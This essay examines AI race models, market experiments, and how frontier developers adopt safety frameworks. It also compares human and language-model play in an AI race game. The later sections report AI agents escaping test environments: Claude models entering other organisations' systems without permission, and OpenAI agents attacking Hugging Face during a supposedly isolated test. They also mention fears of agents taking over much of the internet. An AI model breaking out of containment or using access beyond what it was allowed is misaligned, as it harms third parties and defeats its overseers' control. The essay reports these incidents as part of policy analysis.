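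In RAND's timing model, two countries choose each round whether to accelerate or hold back, until one of them reaches AGI. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20. A country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first, and if either country accelerates, each loses 10 when AGI arrives. In every round without AGI, each country also earns 5 if both hold back or 3 if both accelerate, while one that accelerates alone earns 8. The countries agree to hold back, and each threatens to accelerate for ever if the other does so once. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back is worth 105 and breaking the agreement 83.5. If the chance is 50%, holding back is worth 65 and breaking the agreement 65.5. The threat of retaliation deters less when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because there may be few rounds left in which to retaliate.

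The two sides need not be equal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leading state and a lagging one that each choose between racing, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The model includes the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the perceived cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about what superintelligence takes to build. As the perceived cost rises, the result can shift from a race to a problem of trust, and eventually to a pause that each state prefers whatever the other does. In some cases the leader pauses while the laggard, with less to lose, keeps racing. A basic copying model couldn't produce this last result, because it assumes that any strategy that suits one player suits them all.

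A leader might also try to pay the laggard not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why this tends to fail. A laggard that has received one large payment can race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. Sharing some technology works better, because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start racing again. If being first is very valuable, such a bargain can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large, and it can hold even if the two sides monitor each other imperfectly.

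### Could a copying model include these things?

Stafford and Trager object that Han and colleagues' evolutionary approach does not model strategic choice and relies on a selection process that can weed out unsafe developers. That fairly describes how developers in the model get their strategies, but the strategies themselves can be fairly sophisticated. Conditionally SAFE developers already respond to their rivals, and a modeller can add developers that punish, make pledges or pause when they see a rival pause.

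Such a model would contain threats, but its players wouldn't judge whether they were credible. A copier punishes because its strategy includes punishment, even if carrying it out would be ruinous, and its rival doesn't weigh up the threat beforehand. The threat influences behaviour only after players have suffered the punishment, or seen others suffer it, and compared the results. Private information raises the same difficulty. A strategy could specify how a developer reacts to a rumour about its rival, but the developer would have no beliefs to revise. If the modeller lets developers form expectations and choose the best plan based on them, they no longer choose by imitation, and the model becomes forward-looking.

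Copying models have the most trouble representing a firm that stops to save itself. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm slows down to avoid a disaster that has never happened. A firm that copies others would first need to see one of them gain from stopping, and if the disaster would destroy every firm at once, there would be no survivor to learn from.

### Too many equilibria

The forward-looking models have a serious weakness, which is that they can allow opposite outcomes under the same conditions. At a yearly risk of 7%, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows two firms to pace for ever and never face any danger, or to race until disaster is certain. Assuming that both firms are perfectly rational doesn't determine which will happen. If firms are more patient, there can also be equilibria in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.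 The folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games that Abraham and colleagues cite, shows that patient players can sustain cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

Learning models provide the missing account of how players reach one equilibrium rather than another. In the 7% example with a six-month lag before a rival's new capabilities become visible, each firm can either race from the start or pace until it detects racing and then race too. The table shows the payoffs of the firm on the left, in years of profit.

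| | Rival paces until it detects racing | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace until racing is detected | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| Race | 2.18 | 2.13 |

Both firms pacing and both firms racing are equilibria, but a firm needs to be about 67% sure that its rival will pace before pacing is the better choice. Racing is therefore risk dominant, and it would be the more common outcome in the long run if 100 firms met in pairs and copied one another. Pacing would have the advantage only with a lag of less than about four months, although it remains an equilibrium up to a lag of 13 months. If the two firms had only each other to copy, racing would have the advantage at any lag.

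These predictions are reliable only if the learning rule is realistic, and here the rule requires firms to compare lifetime profits from races that may have ended in disaster. Two firms that talk to each other or trust the same inspector might become 67% sure by other means, but neither kind of model explains how.

Equilibrium analysis also assumes that the players know a great deal. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know the risk of disaster at every level of capability and the profit from each advance. Suppose instead that one firm puts the yearly risk at 3% and the other at 12%. The first sees nothing to gain from pacing, and a threat to race won't change its mind because it already wants to race. The second would slow down while it was ahead even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both countries the same perceptions, and they stress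 that cooperation in practice would need ways to share information and verify what each side is doing.

Copiers avoid this problem because they don't estimate the risk, but copying helps only with dangers that regularly affect payoffs, such as accidents in an established industry.

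## Do rivals in small groups learn by copying?

Theory can't settle whether a few rivals will copy, calculate or plan ahead, but economists have watched people choose in laboratory markets. Two to five people each manage a firm, decide how much to produce and earn real money from their sales. These markets are a good test because each way of deciding should lead to a different output. If Vega-Redondo's theorem describes people, copying will push firms to the competitive output, where nobody makes a profit. Firms that choose their best response should produce less, and firms that manage to restrain one another should produce the least.

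### What four firms do with what they know

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put 120 people into markets of four firms that lasted 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In each period the computer gave every player a two-thirds chance to change output. Theory singles out three results:

| | Total output | Profit of each firm per period |
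|---|---|---|
| The firms maximise their joint profit | 49.5 | 613 |
| Nash equilibrium | 79.2 | 392 |
| Competitive outcome | 99 | 0 |

The markets all had the same rules but differed in what players knew about them. Each condition had six markets, and the averages below exclude the first five periods.

| What the players knew | Average total output |
|---|---|
| How prices and costs work, and their rivals' combined output | 84 |
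| How prices and costs work, and each rival's output and profit | 91 |
| Only their own output and profit | 102 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and a rough outline of the market | 105 |
| Each rival's output and profit, but nothing about the market | 147 |

Players in the first two conditions understood the market equally well. Their software had a button that showed the most profitable response to any output from their rivals. But seeing each rival's profit raised total output from 84 to 91. If the four firms had split those totals equally, each would have earned about 310 per period in the first condition and 190 in the second.

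Players who saw their rivals' profits but had only an outline of the market came close to the competitive result, with an average output of 96 over the last 20 periods. Those without the outline produced so much that they lost money in almost every period. Copying can't explain these losses, because when all firms are losing money, the one that produces least loses least. Copiers would therefore have cut output back to 99. Huck and colleagues suspect that these players didn't understand their situation.

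Individual behaviour was mixed. Huck and colleagues estimated what players moved towards when they changed their output. Of the 24 players who knew both the market and their rivals' profits, 16 moved significantly towards their best response, 11 towards the average output of the others and only 6 towards the output of the most profitable firm. Some moved towards more than one of these. Among players who knew only the outline of the market, the most profitable firm had the strongest influence.

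So most people calculated, at least roughly, when they could, and copied success when they couldn't. A few copiers may have been enough to make the market more competitive. *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000), a later study by the same team, compared markets where firms saw each rival's actions and profits with markets where they saw only averages. The detailed information again led to more competition.

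All of these firms had the same costs. Huck and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Rassenti and colleagues, in which the least efficient of five firms had nine times the production cost of the most efficient. Output in those markets never settled at the Nash equilibrium or any other level, no matter how much the players knew about one another. Frontier AI developers differ in computing power, funding and talent, so they may resemble Rassenti's five unequal firms more than four identical ones.

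### Whose example people follow

The effect of copying depends on which rival a firm copies. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, compared three rules in markets of three firms. A firm can copy the most successful rival, which leads to the competitive outcome. It can form beliefs about its rivals' output and respond to them, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. Or it can follow the "exemplary" firm, the one whose output would give every firm the highest profit if all of them matched it. That rule leads firms to restrict output as a cartel would.

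Offerman and colleagues designed each of the experiment's three information conditions to encourage one of the rules, and they report that the results largely matched this design. In an AI race, a developer that copies could therefore adopt SAFE from a careful rival even while that rival was earning less. To do so, it would have to consider what would happen if every developer behaved like the rival, a step the imitation rule leaves out.

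Whether players can see beyond their own market also matters. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler tested their theory of nine players in three markets in an experiment published in 2007. Changing whose results the players could see changed how much they produced, roughly as the theory predicts. Players were also more likely to copy a better result when the difference in profit was larger, which is the basic idea of the Fermi rule. In the later experiment with unequal costs, Apesteguia and colleagues found that a mixture of imitation and other kinds of learning described the players fairly well.

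Such mixtures seem to be normal. Ding and colleagues review market experiments and conclude that copying and best response usually occur together, in proportions that depend on the information available. One study they cite found that the same individuals used both.

People also change strategy for reasons unrelated to anyone's success. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) estimated the imitation rule from people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma played with neighbours on a virtual grid. Players switched spontaneously, which corresponds to mutation, more often than many models had assumed. Calculations that assume rare mutations, like the earlier ones for three developers, therefore probably overestimate the share of time in which everyone in a small group uses the same strategy.

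### What happens after a thousand rounds

Forty periods may be too few to show how players eventually behave. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets of two and three firms for 1,200 periods. Players saw everyone's output and profit but weren't explicitly told how profits depended on output. Within 50 periods they had driven the price close to cost, as the theory of imitation predicts. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to copiers ignoring the fact that higher output lowers the price. Over the hundreds of periods that followed, however, the firms slowly reduced their output and their profits rose.

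Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, repeated the experiment with two firms and with four, using the prices and costs from the 1997 study. Each period lasted four seconds, and the same people stayed together throughout.

| | Two firms: output of each | Two firms: profit of each | Four firms: output of each | Four firms: profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
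| Periods 1–50 | 37.2 | 729 | 29.1 | 112 |
| Periods 401–800 | 29.5 | 1,098 | 22.8 | 205 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 29.3 | 1,135 | 22.2 | 222 |
| Nash equilibrium | 33.0 | 1,089 | 19.8 | 392 |
| Maximum joint profit | 24.8 | 1,225 | 12.4 | 613 |

Three of the six pairs learned to maintain the output that maximised their joint profit, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the six markets with four firms kept to the joint maximum, and three of them stayed near the competitive output, where profits fall to zero. The proportions are rough because there were only six markets of each kind, but the results point in the same direction as those of Friedman and colleagues.

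Pairs who restrain themselves like this contradict the copying model's most pessimistic prediction, which is that two firms that can only copy each other end up at the competitive output. By analogy, two AI developers might learn to be SAFE even if a model in which they only copy each other predicts that they will be UNSAFE nearly all the time.

They would need time, though. The typical pair took about 400 periods to get consistently below the Nash output, and every period was a complete round with a visible profit. A race to transformative AI won't offer hundreds of comparable rounds, and a serious accident in an early one could end the learning process.

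Four firms may fail to collude where two succeed because each has more to gain by deviating. In these markets, a firm that abandons the output that maximizes joint profit while its rivals keep to it raises its own profit by 12.5% if there are two firms and by 56% if there are four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* tests this explanation. It reproduces the usual finding that firms collude more when there are fewer of them, but the number of firms makes no difference when the experimenters keep the incentives to collude constant.

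In the AI race, the temptation also grows with the number of competitors, because an UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize instead of 1/N of it. If the laboratory result carries over, the size of that temptation matters more than the number of developers. Two developers competing for the whole market could be harder to restrain than five who each expect to keep a share of it.

### An AI race between strangers

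Fernández Domingos and Han ran the experiment that most closely matches the race models. They recruited paid participants through the research website Prolific and paired them as rival companies seeking "technological supremacy". Each pair played the race described earlier, which lasts at least five rounds, with a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The two players chose their moves at the same time, then saw both players' decisions, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The prize was £2, the same as the fixed payment for taking part. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

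Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play UNSAFE less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to be related to how often they played UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, participants chose UNSAFE 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 56% at 60% and 56% at 90%. This indifference to risk greatly reduced their expected payoffs at 90%, where two players who always choose UNSAFE can expect about 7 each, compared with 59 each for two who always choose SAFE.

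The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently from the original model. Simple tests show significantly more UNSAFE play in that group than in the others, but risk level wasn't the only difference between the groups. They played in different months, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and allow for the influence partners have on each other, the differences between risk levels are too small to distinguish from chance.

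### Following the rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for the registered predictions, so they looked for other patterns. They found that participants were more likely to play UNSAFE if their rival had just done so. The table, calculated from two of their regressions, compares the odds of an UNSAFE move with the odds after a round in which both players were SAFE, for players at about the same point in the race. The registered regression differs mainly in allowing for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race.

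| In the previous round | Odds of UNSAFE now: exploratory regression | Odds of UNSAFE now: registered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Both were SAFE | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival was UNSAFE | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Only the player was UNSAFE | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both were UNSAFE | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The reaction to an UNSAFE rival is weaker in the registered regression and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect differences between pairs. But a pair can also become reckless because its members provoke each other, and the regression can't distinguish that from a pair that was reckless from the start.

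Repeating a rival's last move differs from the copying in evolutionary models. In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) distinguish between a tit-for-tat player, who repeats the rival's last move, and a player who copies the rival only if the rival earned more. In the AI race experiment, the two rules lead to different moves only after a round in which the player was UNSAFE and the rival was SAFE. The player has then earned more than the rival and gained half a step. A player who copies success would stay UNSAFE, while a tit-for-tat player would return to SAFE.

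The third row of the table fits tit-for-tat better than copying. If people copied success, the odds of UNSAFE after the kind of round in that row should be well above 1, but in both regressions they are below 1. This is evidence for reciprocity, which the race models already include as the conditionally SAFE strategy, but not for the imitation rule, which governs how strategies spread between developers.

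*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* takes its title from a less certain finding. After a round in which both players were SAFE, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an UNSAFE move by about a third. This effect is barely significant in one version of the exploratory regression and not significant in another. After a round in which the player had been UNSAFE, the estimated effect is reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to be UNSAFE again.

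One reason may be that UNSAFE moves put players ahead, so reckless people are more likely to be in the lead. This makes it hard to tell how a given person reacts to falling behind. The experiment could test this directly by giving a randomly chosen player a head start. The current evidence suggests that a player who has been cautious may stop being cautious after falling behind, but it doesn't show that players who are behind generally take more risks.

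Most of the variation remains unexplained. *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the same data to train a program that predicts each participant's next move from the previous moves, the gap between the players, the risk level and the round. Its balanced accuracy, which weights SAFE and UNSAFE moves equally, is 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What it means that the evolutionary model fits

Fernández Domingos and Han also ask whether an evolutionary model can reproduce the results. In the model, 100 players choose among the four strategies described earlier: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, and two that repeat the rival's last move, one after opening with SAFE and the other after opening with UNSAFE. In the reference version, selection strength is 2 and the mutation rate is 2%. *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the model's predictions as exact figures.

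| Maximum setback risk | Participants playing UNSAFE | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

The model's boldest prediction is that UNSAFE play will fall sharply between the 60% and 90% levels. The researchers registered this comparison in advance, and people behaved the same at both levels.

The model comes much closer with a mutation rate of 5% and a selection strength of 0.01. Fernández Domingos and Han set the mutation rate themselves and then looked for the best-fitting selection strength. At 0.01, with a prize of 100, a player has a 0.52 probability of copying a role model who has earned 10 more and a 0.62 probability of copying one who has earned 50 more. In the reference model, both probabilities are practically 1.

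A model with so little selection will almost inevitably come fairly close to the data here. If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common on average and exactly half of all moves would be UNSAFE at every risk level, because swapping the labels SAFE and UNSAFE leaves the set of strategies unchanged. The participants' averages are 6 to 14 percentage points above 50%. As selection strengthens from zero, the model's predictions move gradually from 50% towards the extremes of the reference version, passing near the data on the way.

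The fit also uses only three risk levels, and the researchers chose the four strategies after seeing how participants behaved. A fixed mixture of cautious, reckless and reciprocating people might match the results just as well without any learning, and introspective players who pay little attention to payoffs might too. The fitted value of 0.01 is best understood as a measure of how noisy the choices were and how weakly they responded to risk.

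A more basic problem is that participants could not copy successful strategies from other races, as the model's players do. Each participant ran one race against one rival and never saw the results of other races. The experiment therefore measures the habits people bring to a first race and how they react to a rival, but it can't show whether people copy successful strategies from strangers.

To test that, participants would have to run many races and see other pairs' results between races. The nine-player market experiment shows that such a design is feasible, since it varied whether people saw their opponents or players in other markets.

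### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* puts AI language models into the race instead of people. In each round, a prompt describes the state of the race and the model answers with a move. The study compares seven model versions, each playing both sides. The table gives the share of UNSAFE moves in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | UNSAFE moves |
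|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano is closest to the human average but doesn't behave much like a person. The rival's last move carries about half the weight in the statistical model that best predicts human moves, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to the human weight, at 51%, although it plays UNSAFE less than half as often as people do. The study also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human participants used all eleven, while most of the language models used only a few.

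The models also respond differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash always plays UNSAFE at a maximum risk of 10%, but its rate falls to 72% at 60% and 54% at 90%. GPT-5-nano's rate stays between 12% and 15% at every risk level. Claude Opus 5 plays UNSAFE in nearly every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, a change as abrupt as the one in the reference evolutionary model. Claude Opus 5 saw no other races, so it can't have learned this by copying more successful players. An abrupt response to risk therefore isn't evidence of imitation.

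The study also covers larger groups, but only with two small OpenAI models. In Han and colleagues' theory, UNSAFE spreads more easily as the number of competitors rises. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows a steady effect of group size. These figures are weak evidence against the theory, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. Adding players also changes the payoffs in each round and lengthens the prompt.

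Small changes in wording can affect a language model's play more than the game does. Telling a model that its company's executive is at the bold end of a six-point scale, rather than the cautious end, raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human participants' measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to their moves. A persona is closer to an instruction than to a trait, so the two aren't equivalent, but the contrast shows how easily an experimenter can produce almost any level of caution in a model.

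A model may also play without correctly tracking the state of the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state and 17% of those about expected payoffs. When the prompt included the correct calculations for the current round, the model's UNSAFE rate was 61%, compared with 52% without them, although the difference could be due to chance. These results show that a model can make a plausible series of moves without understanding the race. Current models may not make the same mistakes, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isn't one of the seven models in the main comparison and far stronger models exist now.

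### From the laboratory to the boardroom

A board or a cabinet could copy its rivals either less or more than the online participants did. The participants had two minutes for each move and at most a few pounds at stake. A company deciding whether to delay a model has weeks and a staff of analysts, which should favour calculation over habit. But the participants saw the exact setback risk on the screen, while an AI company has to guess it. In the laboratory markets, people copied more when they didn't know how their choices affected profits.

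Frontier developers seem to be in a similar position. They can see which rivals attract customers and investment, but nobody can tell them how much a given precaution lowers the chance of a disaster. The four-firm markets suggest that this combination encourages copying, but the long experiments suggest that two or three rivals who compete repeatedly may eventually learn restraint. Which tendency is stronger depends on how many rounds the developers have and how much each could gain by abandoning restraint, and no experiment has yet varied those two factors in an AI race.

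The race experiment left out some features of the real contest. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment didn't test whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would ruin both players. Copying and calculating lead to opposite predictions in that case, so an experiment that included shared disasters would be especially useful. The players also couldn't talk, make promises, call in an inspector or appeal to a government.

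Organisations can change how they make decisions. Ding and colleagues point out that a change of management gives a firm an occasion to reconsider the rule it has been using. A firm in a laboratory experiment has the same manager throughout, but an AI company might follow its rivals under one chief executive and negotiate with them under the next.

The prompted models are worse substitutes for boards than people are, at least for estimating how often developers would choose UNSAFE. The rate at which they choose it ranges from 17% to 83% in the same game, so the estimate depends largely on which model is used. They are more useful for testing an experiment cheaply before people take part, for example to check whether players understand the rules of a race with five companies.

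The effects of information are probably a better guide to how real developers behave than how often people play UNSAFE. The 56% rate depends on the prize, the wording and the participants. In experiments that changed the information players had but kept the market the same, people competed harder when they could see their rivals' profits, whether or not they understood the market.

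## Do frontier developers copy each other's safety practices or bargain over them?

The laboratory markets suggest that frontier developers might copy whichever rivals do well. The practice of publishing safety frameworks has spread widely enough since 2023 to test this against what developers have done.

### Who is in the race

In late 2026 the most capable public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI also train very large models in the United States. In China, a group that includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot is some months behind. By a generous count, about ten developers in the two countries could copy one another (Z in the race models), and three to five compete for the lead (N). Han and colleagues, by contrast, drew their competitors from a population of 100.

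Frontier developers watch each other closely. Staff at one company can test a rival's new model and read its safety report on the day it comes out. Chief executives answer one another in public within hours. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the same day in September 2026.

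It is much harder to see a rival's unreleased models, how strictly its staff apply their own rules, or how many weeks a precaution delayed a launch. A developer would need this information to work out whether the rival's caution had been worthwhile.

### Why a practice spreads

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tracked the spread of anti-smoking rules among the 675 largest American cities. They found evidence of four causes: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition, imitation and coercion. All four have counterparts among AI developers, and each should produce different evidence.

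| Cause | Trace to expect |
|---|---|
| Copying what pays | Companies adopt the practice after earlier adopters have visibly prospered, and drop it if adopters do badly |
| Copying respected peers | Companies adopt it whatever the earlier adopters earn, and borrow its form and vocabulary |
| Reacting to a competitor | Changes closely follow a rival's move, and reverse if the rival reverses |
| Legal compulsion | Adoption bunches at deadlines and follows the wording of the rule |

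Only the first cause corresponds to the imitation rule, and research on companies suggests that it isn't the usual one when outcomes are hard to judge. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty model themselves on others they regard as legitimate or successful. Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner tested a version of this in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (1997) by examining how companies chose an investment bank to advise them on an acquisition. Companies tended to do what many others had done, what large and profitable companies had done, and what had turned out well for others. Uncertainty strengthened the tendency to do what many others had done more consistently than it strengthened the other two.

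Developers can also act alike without influencing each other. If an accident frightens the whole industry, several companies may tighten their rules in the same month, and an observer could mistake this for copying.

### The spread of safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will apply if a model has them.

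| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish theirs (xAI's as a draft) as the Seoul deadline arrives |
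| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin under the European Union's AI Act |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect and obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it |

This record contains hardly any evidence that developers copy safety practices based on commercial success. OpenAI followed Anthropic after three months, too soon for a safety policy to have shown any commercial effect, and OpenAI was by far the bigger business. Under the imitation rule with β = 0.1, a developer that earns 50 more than its role model has only a 0.7% chance of copying it.

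The first three documents resemble one another, as copying among peers would predict. In each, the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests its models against them and attaches safeguards to each threshold, although the terms differ. But the companies also had a common adviser. The evaluation group now called METR had helped Anthropic develop the idea and published a general case for such policies in the same month. The British government also asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so even the second adopter was responding to more than a competitor's example.

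The timing suggests that government pressure led most later adopters to publish safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. A cluster of other developers published theirs in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, when the commitments made in Seoul fell due. The pressure was mild. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, and several signatories had published nothing comparable by the deadline.

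Since then, regulation has become the main reason developers adopt safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice offers developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter asks them to write and apply a framework. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. California's SB 53 gives developers less choice because it applies to every large frontier developer, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A framework that a company first publishes in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the company is copying other developers.

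The law codified what the companies were already doing. Anthropic had a safety framework for two years before it endorsed the bill that would require its rivals to have one. An early adopter that persuades a legislature to bind everyone else no longer depends on rivals choosing to copy it, and the race models don't include this option.

Only about a dozen companies have adopted the practice, too few to separate the causes statistically as Shipan and Volden did with 675 cities. Most plausibly, peers and shared advisers influenced the first few companies, summit deadlines prompted most of the rest, and legal duties now keep the practice in place.

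A document is also much easier to copy than the conduct it describes. An organisation can adopt a structure that outsiders respect and carry on working as before, which sociologists call decoupling. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes disclosures by three companies that had all published frameworks. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems. The spread of frameworks is therefore weak evidence that SAFE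 has spread.

### Rules that depend on the rival

Some frameworks include a clause about less careful competitors. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

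Anthropic had provided for the same case in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. It wrote that it might relax its own safeguards if a competitor were about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge that risk publicly and press the United States government to act. Google likewise wrote in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

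These are conditional strategies that broadly resemble conditionally SAFE play in Han and colleagues' race. They depend on what a rival does rather than what it earns, as most participants' choices in the laboratory race seemed to. But a company wrote each clause before the event it describes, so it had to imagine a rival's future choice and plan a response. A learner that compares current payoffs does not have this foresight.

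The three competitors may have copied the clause from each other, since they all published versions of it within about six months. But they also faced the same problem at the same time, so their legal departments could have arrived at similar wording independently.

A developer can change what its rival does by publishing in advance how it will respond to a breach. Suppose each generation of models is a separate race between two developers, with a setback risk of 0.6, and UNSAFE development is again 1.5 times as fast as SAFE. If only the prize matters and is worth 100 per step, each developer earns 50 when both are SAFE. A developer that is UNSAFE alone earns 60 (0.4 × 1.5 × 100), and two UNSAFE developers earn 30 each. One developer has published a clause saying it will turn UNSAFE if the other does, but it needs two generations to confirm a breach. A rival that turns UNSAFE gains 10 in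 each of those two generations and loses 20 in every later one, so it comes out ahead only if fewer than three generations remain. A rival that can calculate this beforehand can stay SAFE for most generations.

OpenAI's clause is deliberately weak as a deterrent, though. A company that must stay more careful than its rival, and must not add much to the danger, can't retaliate in full. The clause mainly protects OpenAI from falling behind. Its conditions also limit how far two companies with similar clauses could push each other to weaken their safeguards, because neither could drop to the other's level if each had to remain the more careful one.

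Anthropic's footnote and Tan's model both rest on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. If Anthropic's restraint could still influence the rival, relaxing would add more risk than Anthropic assumes in the footnote.

In February 2026 Anthropic built its rivals' conduct into the structure of its policy. The third version separates precautions the company intends to take whatever others do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits Anthropic more strongly to delaying development of a dangerous model when the company has a clear lead than when careless rivals are level with it. Critics saw a broken promise, because earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind, with only the footnote as an exception. Either way, the company was considering what a precaution achieves if nobody else takes it, which a developer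 that simply copied its rivals would not do.

### A public offer to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian states would carry on. In September, he reversed much of that position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons. The first was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

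The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei worried that similar but more capable agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. A developer that only copied others would have learned almost nothing from the attack, since OpenAI's payoff barely changed. Amodei was responding to another company's incident because of the losses a future one might cause.

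His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify it.

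Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, and asked governments to make competitors do the same. It made the other two steps conditional on coordination. This order makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to respond, because admitting evaluators is relatively easy and doesn't require anyone to slow down, but it gives rivals a way to confirm later promises about speed. Amodei also argued that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, so he was considering relative position as well as safety.

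ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied by also committing to embedded evaluators, a few days after publishing its own call for mandatory national safety rules. Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be and that pacing would be worth the cost. The practice spread from one leading company to another in less than a week, before either could have observed its effect on revenue, recruitment or safety, which rules out copying based on observed results. Respect for a peer, pressure to match a competitor and shared alarm about the July attack remain possible explanations, and OpenAI had the strongest reason of any company to reassure the public.

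Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he holds each company responsible for making its own technology safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects market forces and competition to push companies towards safe models. It also reports that Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

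In the race model's terms, Zuckerberg believes the industry is in the compliance zone, where SAFE companies do better and safe behavior spreads without intervention, while Amodei fears it is in the dilemma zone. They disagree about whether the market punishes carelessness soon enough. It may do so for failures customers notice, such as leaked data or a faulty product. It offers much less protection against a rare disaster that would also ruin competitors, because the careless company looks successful until the disaster happens.

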